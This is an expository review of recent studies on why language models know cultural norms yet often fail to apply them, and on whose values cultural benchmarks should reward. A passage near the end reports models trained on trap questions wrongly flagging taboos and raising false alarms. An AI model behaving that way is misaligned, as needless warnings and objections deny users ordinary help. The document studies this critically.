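Adding one sentence to the prompt made Gemini use Arabic cultural norms it already knew, so lack of knowledge was not why its earlier answers had left them out. After learning a custom, a model must still complete several steps to give a suitable reply, and it can fail at any of them.

### From a known custom to a suitable answer

The table compares what a model has to do to plan a good menu for a host's six Indonesian colleagues with what it has to do to answer a direct question about alcohol.

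| Task | The host's request for a menu | "Do most Muslims in Indonesia avoid alcohol?" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the custom | Many Indonesians avoid alcohol | The same |
| Notice that it matters | The only cue is the word "Indonesia" | The question mentions alcohol and religion |
| Choose among the customs that apply | Alcohol, pork, and the habits of guests from other religions | The question concerns one custom |
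| Weigh it against the request | The host may be hoping to serve wine | Nobody has asked for anything else |
| Carry it into the answer | Keep wine out of the sauce as well as the glasses | "Yes" |

The direct question tests recall and requires almost none of the other tasks. If a model succeeds at each of the five tasks 90% of the time, provided it has succeeded at the ones before it, it will answer 90% of direct questions correctly but plan a suitable menu only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A model can therefore score high on knowledge and still often fail to act on it.

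These tasks describe what a good answer requires, but a model may not perform them one at a time. It can also produce a good menu without knowing the custom, for example if it never suggests wine unless a user asks. NormAd's levels of context help separate recalling a norm from applying it, but every NormAd prompt asks whether someone's behaviour is acceptable, so the model can infer that some norm is relevant.

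### Respect for customs that models know

*AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models speak more respectfully about the customs they know best. It used about 4,800 short descriptions of customs in 22 countries, taken from the Chinese foreign ministry, the Cultural Atlas and a cross-cultural training company. For each description, the Chinese model Qwen3-Max wrote roughly five multiple-choice questions and five offensive requests, which four annotators checked.

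One description defines "face" in China as honour, good reputation or respect. A multiple-choice question tests knowledge of what the concept represents. In the matching request, a consultant in Shanghai complains that colleagues avoid saying no. The consultant asks the model to argue that the Chinese "obsession" with face prevents honest communication and that people should abandon it for Western-style directness. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o-mini then scored the replies for respect.

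| Model | Knowledge | Respect (out of 100) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.7% | 54.2 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 55.6 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.1% | 59.9 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.4% | 70.2 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.2% | 71.2 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 51.4 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.4% | 84.6 | −0.03 |

The last column shows the correlation between how many questions a model answered correctly about a description and how respectful it was about that description. The correlations are all close to zero, and Kang and colleagues conclude that respect for a culture is decoupled from knowledge of it.

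However, a correlation would have been hard to detect because the scores varied so little. All seven models got more than 80% of the questions right, and with only about five questions per description, many descriptions must have had perfect or nearly perfect scores. Similarly, if everyone in a class scores between 85% and 95% on a vocabulary test, the scores won't predict who writes the best essay, even though vocabulary matters for writing.

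Kang and colleagues partly address this by comparing descriptions on which a model scored above 80% with those on which it scored below 20%. Three models were slightly less respectful about the customs they knew well. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, averaged 61.3 for the customs it knew well and 65.1 for those it knew badly. None of the differences was statistically significant, probably because the models scored below 20% on very few descriptions.

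The result also depends on what one compares. Across the published averages for the 22 countries, the linear correlation between knowledge and respect is 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 7B and close to zero for Qwen3-Max. All the models except GPT-4o-mini rank in the same order on knowledge and on respect. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that knowledge and respect are unrelated, but they don't show that knowledge causes respect, since larger models tend to do better at both and some models do better at both for English-speaking countries.

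A more basic problem is that the offensive requests don't test most of the tasks in the host's request. The prompt describes the custom, so the model needn't recall it or notice that it matters. It mainly has to weigh respect for the custom against what the user wants. A model that knows what ancestor worship means to Vietnamese families may still write an essay against it because someone asked for one. GPT-4o-mini, which scored high on knowledge, may have scored low on respect only because it does what users tell it to.

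Kang and colleagues also put false cultural information into the prompt. Knowledge scores fell by 35 to 38 percentage points in the three models they tested, but respect scores rose by 1.0 to 10.5 points. They argue that respect would have fallen too if it depended on knowledge. This is suggestive, but false information in a prompt doesn't remove what a model has learned, and any extra material about a culture may make a model's answers more polite.

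Their most useful result comes from training Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of replies. The model was trained to prefer a reply that was respectful and used knowledge of the custom over one that was offensive, or respectful but generic. The model's average respect score rose from 55.6 to 67.6, while its knowledge score hardly changed.

All the training examples concerned Chinese customs, yet the score rose by 11.7 points for Ethiopia and 12.8 for Vietnam, compared with 12.6 for China. The model can't have learned Ethiopian table manners from these examples, so it must have learned a way of replying. It may have learned to draw on what it knows about a custom, or just to defend any custom that a user attacks. Training another copy to prefer respectful but generic replies would help distinguish these two possibilities.

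### Taboos hidden in ordinary requests

A request that never mentions the custom is a better test of whether a model notices that the custom applies. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and tests models on them in English, Chinese and Spanish. One taboo is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. A knowledge question asks directly whether someone can give such a hat. A trap question asks for advice, a story or a recommendation that would involve breaking a taboo, but doesn't say that the act is taboo.

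The models fell into between 63% and 92% of the traps, depending on the model and language. For two models, the researchers also checked whether the model had recognised each taboo when they asked directly. These are the results in English:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the taboo and respected it | 27.2% | 28.9% |
| Recognised the taboo and broke it | 68.2% | 63.2% |
| Did not recognise the taboo and broke it | 3.3% | 4.9% |
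| Did not recognise the taboo but respected it | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Recognising a taboo seems to have made very little difference to whether a model broke it. GPT-4o-mini broke 71% of the taboos it recognised and 73% of those it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 69% and 62%. The figures for unrecognised taboos are rough because there were few of them.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. He and colleagues told their annotators to delete any trap question that did not make a model break the taboo. This is a sensible way to collect difficult questions, but it makes failures look far more common than they would be in ordinary conversations. Their count of recognised taboos also seems too high, because it includes 95% of the taboos for GPT-4o-mini even though that model answered only 76% of the knowledge questions correctly.

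The definition of breaking a taboo is also very broad. An AI judge counts a reply as a violation even if it avoids the offensive behaviour, unless it also points out or rejects the problem in the request. If a host asked which wine to serve to Muslim guests and the model suggested pomegranate juice without explaining why, the definition would require the judge to count this as a failure, even though a tactful friend might give the same answer.

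The researchers used sample traps to guide question-writing, including a request for a story about two people who bond while smoking in a busy Spanish café, where smoking is banned. Fictional characters often break rules, and many Spanish readers wouldn't be offended. A model could recognize the ban, treat it as irrelevant to the story, and still fail the test.

Unexpectedly, several models also committed more violations when the culture in question was close to the one associated with the prompt's language, with correlations of around −0.45 to −0.49 between cultural distance and violations. Perhaps the mention of a distant country is a cue that customs may differ, and a familiar setting lacks that cue. If so, the models fail to detect that a custom is relevant, since they usually have more knowledge of the familiar cultures.

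### Separating what a model knows from how it uses it

*CultureForest* tests whether a model can apply several norms at once. Each of its 5,378 questions covers a situation in one of 53 countries or regions and depends on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. Only one of the four options satisfies all three norms. Depending on the test format, the model picks one option, judges each option separately, or writes its own answer without seeing any options.

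| Model | Picks the right option | Judges all four options correctly | Free-text score (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% | 27.3% | 26.8 |

As with CulturalBench's Hard format, some of the drop between the first two columns comes from requiring four correct judgements instead of one. People may also acceptably break some norms in certain circumstances, so a model may be justified in accepting an option that breaks only such a norm.

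Free-text replies fail differently from replies to trap questions. When the request doesn't push models towards offensive advice, they seldom give it, but they often leave out the relevant custom. A small model trained for the purpose classifies each reply as following a norm, breaking it or doing neither. For norms that people should never break, Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies followed the norm 69.4% of the time, broke it 0.4% of the time and did neither 30.2% of the time. Even the small models tested broke norms in no more than 1.5% of cases.

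For the dinner, a menu without alcohol would cause no offence, but a general recommendation to "serve drinks your guests will enjoy" would not stop the host from buying wine.

To separate knowledge from its use, the researchers asked models about each norm directly. A model counts as knowing a norm if it says the norm is true and its opposite is false. They then compared questions for which a model knew two or three of the norms with questions for which it knew one or none. A model's accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

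Accuracy = share of questions with norms known × accuracy on those + share with norms unknown × accuracy on those

Suppose a model knows the relevant norms for 80% of questions. If it answers 60% of those questions correctly and 40% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. Teaching it the remaining norms would raise its accuracy to only 60% if it used them no better than the ones it already knew. Getting it to answer correctly whenever it already knows the norms would raise its accuracy to 88%.

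Real models showed both effects. The leading models were more accurate when they knew the norms. But GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of them despite knowing the smallest share of norms. In the Qwen3.5 family, knowing the norms made almost no difference for the two smallest versions, which have 0.8 and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but it made a clear difference from 4 billion upwards. Small models may therefore have a good deal of knowledge that they can't apply.

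One weakness is that a model counts as having the knowledge even if it misses one of the three norms, and even if that norm decides the answer. The researchers largely address this with another test, in which the prompt states all three norms. Accuracy improved for the models they tested, but the leading models kept roughly the same ranking, and the gain stopped growing among the larger Qwen models. Any errors that remain in this test can't be due to a failure to recall the norms.

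### False rules in the prompt

A prompt can also state a wrong norm rather than leave one out. Arif and colleagues used multiple-choice scenarios to show that models usually follow a false rule about a country even if they can answer correctly without it. They then tested whether the model had lost the correct knowledge or still had it but failed to use it when given the rule.

They focused on free-text answers to scenarios that a model had answered correctly when given only the country. After a false rule was added, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct advice in 25.5% of these scenarios, Gemma 3 12B in 17.6% and Qwen 3.5 27B in 53.3%. The researchers then changed the internal calculations of Llama and Gemma so that neither could read the false rule while writing its answers. The share of correct answers rose to 88.9% for Llama and 85.7% for Gemma.

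Blocking a sentence completely is almost the same as deleting it, so it isn't surprising that the earlier answers came back. Blocking the rule in only a few layers is more informative. Doing this in four of Llama's 32 layers raised the share of correct answers to 66.0%, and doing it in six of Gemma's 48 layers raised the share to 73.2%. The false rule apparently takes effect mostly in the middle layers, and Arif and colleagues found that a true rule takes effect at about the same depth. The models seem to follow rules with little checking.

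How trustworthy a false rule sounds affects the models most. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched the real custom when the researchers presented the same false rules in different ways.

| How the prompt presents the false rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advice from a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| As a plain statement | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
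| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| With the user's doubts about it | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen gave the correct advice in 91% of cases when the user sounded unsure, but in only 5% when the user mentioned a guide. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain the drop. It is reasonable to trust a guidebook more than hearsay, but the size of the effect is surprising.

In these failures, the model has to weigh two claims about a fact, one of which is false. In the attacks on ancestor worship, it had to weigh a custom against the user's wishes, and people may reasonably disagree about the result.

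### What happens when the prompt supplies the norms

If models have knowledge that they don't use, stating the relevant norms before they answer should help. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. The first reads a user's question and writes down the norms that apply. The second, which is left unchanged, uses the question and those norms to write an answer. For example, norms about suitable clothing may be relevant to a request for advice on sunscreen, but the second model tends to mention clothing only after the first has pointed it out.

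The test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark of cultural queries with a known norm for each. Qwen3.5 4B answered all the questions, and only the source of help changed. The first score is the percentage of answers with at least one claim that matches the known norm. The second is the average share of an answer's claims about norms that match the known norm.

| Help before answering | Answers that state the norm | Matching share of claims |
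|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| The same model reasons first | 57.6% | 37.7% |
| An untrained 9B model writes the norms | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| A trained 9B model writes the norms | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writes the norms | 84.3% | 49.4% |

Help from another model clearly improved the answers. Even the untrained model raised the first score by 20.3 points, so most of the benefit didn't come from the special training. When people checked answers to 50 scenarios, the answers stated the right norm 75% of the time with help from an untrained model that had seen three examples, 73% with help from the trained model, and 51% with no help.

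It is less clear that the norms brought out knowledge the answering model already had. When Qwen3.5 4B reasoned by itself first, the score rose by only 5.2 points. The much larger gains came with norms from bigger models, which probably knew more, so part of the benefit could be new information. The reasoning prompt may also have been less effective because it didn't specifically ask for norms.

Two other results suggest that new information isn't the whole explanation. The trained 9B model improved both scores for all 14 answering models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. A 27B model is unlikely to know less about customs than a 9B model from the same period. Giving the answering model the three most relevant norms from the training data didn't help, and it lowered the first score slightly, to about 50%. Deciding which norm fits the question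 seems to be a large part of the task.

Supplying norms can also make a model's answers worse. On another set of questions, from CultureBank, norms from the untrained model reduced the share of answers stating the right norm from 81.3% to 67.7%. Part of the drop occurred because an answer scored zero if the model supplying the norms failed to produce usable ones. But a wrong or irrelevant norm can also distract a model, as happened with the false rules.

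These scores also reward stating a norm. If the host receives a menu without wine and no explanation, the menu respects the custom but scores zero because it makes no claim about what Indonesians do. An answer that mentions that some guests may not drink scores well and is often more helpful, though someone who asks for a menu probably doesn't want a long explanation of Indonesian manners.

### Whether better prompts or models will close the gap

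Much of the gap appears to be a problem of elicitation, meaning that the model has the knowledge but an ordinary prompt doesn't bring it out. When a user expressed doubt about a false rule, without giving any facts about the country, Qwen's share of correct answers nearly doubled. Training on Chinese customs made Llama more respectful about Ethiopian ones. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also learned to resist false rules when Arif and colleagues trained them on examples that corrected such rules. After the training, 85% to 92% of their answers matched the real custom, and the figures were equally high for countries that weren't in the training data.

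Training on knowledge alone had the opposite effect. When the same team trained the models on correct answers about many countries, without any false rules, the models gave better advice about customs but became more likely to follow a false rule. Llama's share of correct answers under a false rule fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. A developer who responds to a poor result by adding more facts could therefore make this failure worse.

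Training on trap questions also helps. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 658 trap questions paired with answers that refused the request, gave a reason and suggested an alternative. The share of traps it fell into dropped from 67.5% to 22.0%. Some of the improvement is in the form of the replies, because the judge rewards answers that identify the taboo and the training taught the model to write such answers. Still, the model had to find the right taboo, or at least a plausible one, in requests that didn't mention it.

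However, these methods tend to make a model more cautious in general. After training on trap questions alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on direct questions fell from 75.6% to 69.0% because it reported taboos where there were none. Adding questions based on the World Values Survey to the training fixed this in English, where accuracy rose to 78.1% and the model fell into 23.3% of traps. The models that learned to resist false rules followed true rules 5 to 7 points less often than before.

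False alarms matter because most requests don't involve a taboo. If 5% of requests for menus did, and a model warned the host in 80% of those cases and 10% of the others, then 1,000 requests would produce 40 useful warnings and 95 unnecessary ones. About 70% of the warnings would be mistaken, and hosts might soon stop reading them. A 10% false alarm rate is realistic for a good model. When He and colleagues asked in English about acts that were acceptable in the country concerned, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly objected to 10.8% of them, and the other models objected to more.

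Better prompting is similarly limited, because the hosts who most need help are those who haven't noticed the problem and so won't write "some of them may not drink." A developer can instead tell a model to consider the customs of everyone a user mentions, whatever the request. This should catch many problems the model would otherwise miss, but it also creates more chances for the model to flag a problem that doesn't exist.

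More capable models may be better at balancing alertness and selectivity. Qwen 3.5 27B resisted plainly stated false rules far more often than the two smaller models, and in *CultureForest* larger models made better use of their knowledge. Longer reasoning is less promising. Claude Sonnet 4 judged all four options correctly 52.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 49.3% with it, and its free-text score also fell slightly. Longer reasoning doesn't by itself make a model recall the right custom, though newer models may do better.

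Models also fail because they never learned some customs, and prompting cannot fix that. Even after training, the models in Arif and colleagues' study gave the documented advice in fewer than 79% of scenarios when given only the country.

Noticing a custom and checking a doubtful rule are skills with fairly clear right answers, so developers can train them and measure progress. Weighing a custom against a request also takes judgment. If the host says that two of the guests love wine and asks for a bottle to go with the beef, a model that recalls everything relevant about Indonesia must still decide how much the other four guests' possible discomfort matters. Indonesians would disagree about this, so neither more knowledge nor a better prompt can settle it.

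## Which values an appropriate answer should follow

When people in a country would answer a question differently, benchmark makers have to decide whose answer counts. Many treat the most common answer as the right one for everybody there. This is often harmless. For example, a tourist who asks whether to take off their shoes in a Japanese home wants to know what most Japanese hosts expect. The practice is harder to defend when people disagree about what is right.

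### Three cases that test the majority view

A woman in India writes, "I'm getting divorced. How should I tell my parents?" Pew Research Center found that 65% of Indian adults call divorce morally wrong. A model that followed this majority would try to change her mind, although she has already decided and only wants help with the conversation. An appropriate answer would use the survey result to help her prepare for the possibility that her parents may disapprove, without judging her for the divorce.

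If a user gives no hint of their views, the majority opinion is the best single guess at them. But on divorce, this guess would be wrong for about one Indian adult in three.

The second case is a user abroad. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tour-guide program that answers questions about alcohol in Saudi Arabia. One possible answer explains the general prohibition under Islamic law and suggests other drinks. Another adds that Riyadh's diplomatic quarter has licensed venues for non-Muslim diplomats and that the rules for tourists may change.

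A benchmark that records only a country and an answer leaves out whom the user's choice affects. Suppose a Danish engineer in Riyadh asks what to serve her Saudi colleagues at a birthday dinner. She would offer wine at home, but she shouldn't in Riyadh, because it could offend her guests and get her into legal trouble. Host-country norms are a worse guide for a Saudi student in Copenhagen who asks how to get through a party where everyone drinks, since whether he drinks is his own business. A model that followed Danish opinion might encourage him to try a beer, when he needs a polite way to refuse one.

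In the third case, a landlord asks for help writing a polite letter that turns away a couple because of their religion. Most people in the country wouldn't want the couple as neighbours either. The letter would match both local opinion and the landlord's wishes, but it would deny two people a home because of their faith, and they aren't in the conversation to object. If "appropriate" meant "agrees with the majority", the letter would be appropriate by definition. Wu and colleagues warn against this kind of uncritical alignment when a practice perpetuates discrimination or violates basic human rights. A model still needs information about the prejudice, since the couple might ask it where they could live safely.

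### Four targets for a benchmark

A benchmark could reward a model for matching the majority, reproducing the spread of opinion, adapting to the individual, or describing the disagreement without taking a side. The table shows what a model might do if it pursued only one of these targets.

| Target | Woman telling her parents | Engineer planning a dinner | Landlord refusing a couple |
|---|---|---|---|
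| Match the majority | Discourages the divorce | Depends on which country counts | Writes the letter |
| Reproduce the spread | Discourages the divorce about 65% of the time | Depends on which country counts | Usually writes the letter |
| Adapt to the individual | Helps her tell them | May suggest wine | Writes the letter |
| Describe the disagreement | Explains that Indians disagree about divorce | Explains both countries' customs | Gives the case for and against refusing |

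No target produces a good answer to all three requests.

The best argument for **matching the majority** is that a widely held view will offend the fewest people and comes from local people rather than a company on another continent. The usual objection is that this is relativism, because it makes right and wrong depend on how many people in a country hold a view. If 60% of people in one country approve of the landlord's refusal and 40% do in the country next door, the model would write the letter in the first country and decline in the second, even though the couple is the same in both.

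A defender can reply that a fixed default also imposes someone's values. In Tao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's default answers were far closer to Finland's values than to Jordan's, so a developer who keeps those defaults everywhere is not neutral.

But the reply doesn't show that the majority should decide instead. If no moral standard holds across cultures, neither does the standard that a model should always follow the local majority. The couple also belong to the country, so respect for its culture doesn't justify counting their neighbours' opinion and not theirs. A developer could reasonably let a model adapt to local views on wine or family duties and still have it refuse to help with discrimination anywhere. The developer would have to defend that refusal as a moral position, because it isn't neutral.

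**Reproducing the spread of opinion** keeps minority views visible, and it is the right target for a researcher using a model in place of a survey sample. It is an odd target for advice, because each user gets only one reply. If a model's answers followed the Pew percentages, some Indian users would read that divorce is wrong and others that it isn't, purely by chance.

The example of the woman getting divorced is the best argument for **adapting to the individual**, since she knows more about her own values than any survey can show. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, raise two objections: collecting enough data about each user is expensive, and one person's preferences can't settle what is appropriate when relationships and shared expectations matter. For example, a menu that suits only the host's taste may be wrong for all six guests.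 Wu and colleagues propose that developers first make sure a system represents a region's different groups, for example by offering several languages, and then let each user choose. Without that first step, a system that has learned mostly from the majority may steer everyone towards the majority.

**Describing the disagreement** leaves the decision to the user. Rahman and Salam (2025), in *CCD-Bench*, recommend that a model lay out several options, explain the trade-offs and name the values behind each. This works well for users who are still deciding. But some tasks require a choice, such as whether to include wine on a menu, and people who consider a question settled may dislike hearing that it is open, as some of Altinisik and colleagues' Arabic-speaking raters did. Someone also has to decide which views to include. Giving the landlord a balanced list of arguments, for example, treats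 religious discrimination as a reasonable option.

### How 105 evaluations divide

Wu and colleagues reviewed 105 text-only datasets for cultural evaluation and classified 102 of them (97.1%) as majority-focused, meaning that they mainly test a group's dominant or typical patterns. They classified the other three, GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and KorNAT, as diversity-aware, meaning that they explicitly include variation within the group.

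Two of the researchers independently labelled each dataset by its scoring rule, and a third decided when they couldn't agree. Datasets scored on accuracy generally counted as majority-focused, and those scored by comparing distributions of answers, for example by Jensen–Shannon distance, counted as diversity-aware.

This shortcut is sensible, but it classifies some benchmarks in surprising ways. KorNAT's answer key contains the whole spread of Korean opinion, yet its main scoring rule gives the highest score to a model that always chooses the most popular answer. BLEnD, which the survey counts as majority-focused, accepts a snack that only one of five local people mentioned. The 97.1% figure is therefore a fair guide to how researchers score their tests, but is less reliable for judging how much variation in answers they allow.

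All three diversity-aware datasets concern values. Wu and colleagues found none among the 19 datasets on food and drink or the 59 on social and political relations. But customs also vary within a country. In Taiwan, a clock is traditionally a bad gift because the phrase for giving one sounds like sending someone off to their death. A clock company could avoid mentioning gifts altogether, or it could find out which customers still care. A test of Singaporean food that covers only Chinese dishes leaves out Malay and Indian cooking.

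The way researchers define groups makes this variation harder to see. Of the 105 datasets, 80 define groups by region and 61 by language, but only eight by religion. The host could better predict whether a guest drinks from the guest's religion than from their nationality.

The survey's two categories also correspond to only the first two targets. A test of whether a model adapts to one user or describes a disagreement fairly doesn't clearly fit either category. Even the spread of people's answers is hard to reproduce by prompting. When Wu and colleagues used a prompt that asked for diverse perspectives on GlobalOpinionQA questions about Southeast Asian countries, the distance from people's answers fell by only 3.97%.

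### Inferring an answer key from agreement

Sometimes researchers don't know whether a group shares a view. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists introduced in 1986, addresses this by treating a survey like an exam without an answer key. Suppose an anthropologist asks villagers which plants relieve a fever. Those who know will tend to name the same plants, while those who are guessing will tend to name different ones. Researchers can therefore use the pattern of agreement to estimate both what the answers are and who knows them.

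Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, apply the theory to the World Values Survey. They first calculate how closely each pair of respondents agrees, as a correlation across all the questions on a topic. They then look for the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. Each respondent has a loading, v, which is high if their answers fit the pattern. Dividing by a loading near the top of the range (the 99th percentile) gives their "competence":

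Competence = |v| ÷ 99th percentile of |v|

The inferred answer to a question is an average in which more competent people count for more:

Consensus answer = Σ(competence × answer) ÷ Σ competence

The same calculation produces a series of eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each successive pattern accounts for. One shared pattern explains most of the agreement if the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second, but not if the two are similar. The table shows this for six fictional people. In the first column, every pair has a correlation of 0.6. In the second, the people form a group of four and a group of two, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0 between them.

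| | One group of six | Groups of four and two |
|---|---|---|
| First eigenvalue | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Third eigenvalue | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share explained by the first pattern | 67% | 47% |
| Competence of the four | 1 | 1 |
| Competence of the two | 1 | 0 |

In the second column, the first eigenvalue is only 1.75 times the second, which suggests that one answer key won't fit everyone. A low ratio can also mean that people don't agree with each other at all, but here the second eigenvalue is well above the third, which points to a second group.

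The last row shows what "competence" means when the questions are about values. The two people in the smaller group agree with each other as much as the four do, and they may understand their own community perfectly, but they get a competence of 0 and their answers have no effect on the consensus. Giving less weight to people who differ from the rest makes sense for fever plants, because those people are probably mistaken, but a Balinese Hindu who sees nothing wrong with wine isn't mistaken about Indonesia. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that higher competence means closer agreement with the majority's answers, not better cultural knowledge.

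Their formula also drops the sign of the loading. If two halves of a sample gave exactly opposite answers, everyone could still get a high competence score. This is probably rare in real surveys, but anyone using the method to look for divided societies should check the signs.

### Ten models and ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor asked ten models, including GPT-4o and five versions of Qwen, 146 survey questions on 12 topics. They used six prompts, most of which asked how someone from a named country would answer, so they had 60 sets of replies for each country.

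They first analysed people and models together. People had the highest average competence on several topics, including migration and social trust, but on others, such as economic values, at least one model scored higher than people. Nearly everyone disagrees with the majority on something, so a model that always gives the typical answer will score higher on this measure than most citizens. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that the model understood a country better than its citizens.

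They then analysed people and models separately. The table gives the share of questions on which the two groups had the same consensus answer. It also gives the difference between models and people in how much of the agreement within each group a single pattern explained. A positive difference means the models agreed with one another more closely than the people did.

| Topic | Same answer, five less diverse countries | Same answer, five more diverse countries | Difference in agreement, less diverse | Difference in agreement, more diverse |
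|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.176 | +0.167 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.121 | +0.228 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.150 | +0.202 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.305 | −0.031 |

The models mostly gave the majority's answer to questions about religion, but they understated how much people disagree. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but their shared answers usually differed from people's.

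Pothugunta and Lalor treat the excess agreement as a sign that models flatten human diversity. Their prompts probably caused some of that agreement. Sixty estimates of a typical Mexican's answer should agree more than the answers of 60 Mexicans describing their own views, just as 60 estimates of the average height in Mexico would vary less than 60 people's heights. Half of the models also belong to one family, which may add to the agreement. The happiness result is hard to interpret as a finding about values because the questions include whether the respondent's family has gone without food or medicine in the past year.

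The study classifies countries as "single-culture" or "multi-culture" by their ethnic diversity, measured as the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, rather than by the eigenvalues. Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany are single-culture, and the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru are multi-culture. But ethnic diversity doesn't reliably indicate how much a country's residents disagree about a topic such as divorce. Only one of the 12 topics, happiness and well-being, showed a clearly significant difference between the two groups of countries in how the models' agreement compared with people's.

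### Re³Culture and people's own priorities

An answer key inferred from agreement leaves out why people gave their answers. For the Re³Culture dataset, Yao and colleagues asked people directly for their reasons. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered a total of more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations.

The questions came from sources such as chatbot conversations and earlier datasets. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to select questions where values or norms determine the answer, and kept only those that AI models answered differently when playing members of different cultures. Participants then chose questions that they considered important, realistic and distinctive for their own culture. For each question, they selected the values that mattered, ranked them, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid.

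Each participant gave one set of answers describing what they personally think is right and another describing what they believe their community expects. The dataset has no single answer key and keeps every individual's judgements, so the participants decide what a good answer is and can disagree with each other.

Demographic groups within a culture often differed in their values. The average difference between them was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. These groups also differed from the full sample more than random subsets did, which suggests that the differences weren't just due to chance in small groups.

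Participants' personal values also differed from what they thought their community expected, and models simulating members of a culture usually came closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal values. This is a problem for someone like the woman in India, because a model told to answer as a person from her country may reproduce what people there think their neighbours believe, even where many of them privately disagree.

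People's priorities also depended on the situation. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction much more weight in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). A person's answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who adapts a model to a person's questionnaire answers would therefore learn very little from them about what that person wants in a particular case.

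Users' choices between replies may also be a poor guide to their values, because a user may choose a clear, useful answer over one they agree with. In an earlier dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, Yao and colleagues found that only 11.4% of users' explanations for preferring a reply mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

People can reach the same conclusion from different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy, while the Chinese participant stressed public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a story that was true but likely to cause unrest. A test that recorded only "agree" would not capture this difference.

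Re³Culture probably overstates how much cultures differ in ordinary life, because researchers and participants chose questions for their distinctiveness. It also covers only four Asian cultures. But it suits cases like the divorce better than a national average does, because it separates what people want from what they think others expect of them.

### CCD-Bench and ten answers to one dilemma

CCD-Bench tests what a model does when it must choose between cultures. Rahman and Salam took 2,182 open-ended questions from an earlier benchmark, on subjects such as family, work and education. Their example is how a family should share responsibilities, which people might decide by merit, age or gender equality.

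OpenAI's o3 wrote ten one-sentence answers to each question. Each answer represents one of ten groups of societies from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies, but doesn't name the group. Five reviewers and a meta-reviewer checked that each answer would seem reasonable to the people it represented and that it differed from the other nine. The model under test picks one answer and explains why, and no choice is right or wrong.

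A model choosing at random would pick each group's answer 10% of the time. The 17 models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time on average, compared with 5.8% for the Middle East and North Africa and 5.6% for Eastern Europe. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Nordic answer was also the most frequent choice in all seven subject areas. The researchers balanced the order of the options, so a tendency to choose the first option can't explain the result.

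This supports the reply that a fixed default reflects someone's values, but it doesn't show that the models hold Nordic ones. o3 may have written the Nordic answers in a more balanced or persuasive way. The models cited gender equality in only 5.7% of their explanations, which is surprising if a commitment to Nordic values drove their choices, though many of the dilemmas may not involve gender. It would help to know whether people from other cultures, such as Egyptians, also prefer the Nordic answer when nobody tells them where it came from. If they do, the models' preference would look much less like a cultural bias.

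o3 generated the answer attributed to each culture, though nobody decided which answer was right. Each of its sentences represents about six societies on average, and six reviewers are very unlikely to have first-hand experience of all 62. A reviewer can confirm that an answer would seem reasonable in Eastern Europe without knowing whether most people there, or any particular minority, would give it.

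The format also conflicts with Rahman and Salam's own advice that models should present several options and let the user decide, because their test requires a model to pick one. If a model followed that advice and replied with three options and the values behind each, the researchers would have no choice to count. They could test this behaviour by letting models answer freely and asking people from each culture whether the reply described their position fairly.
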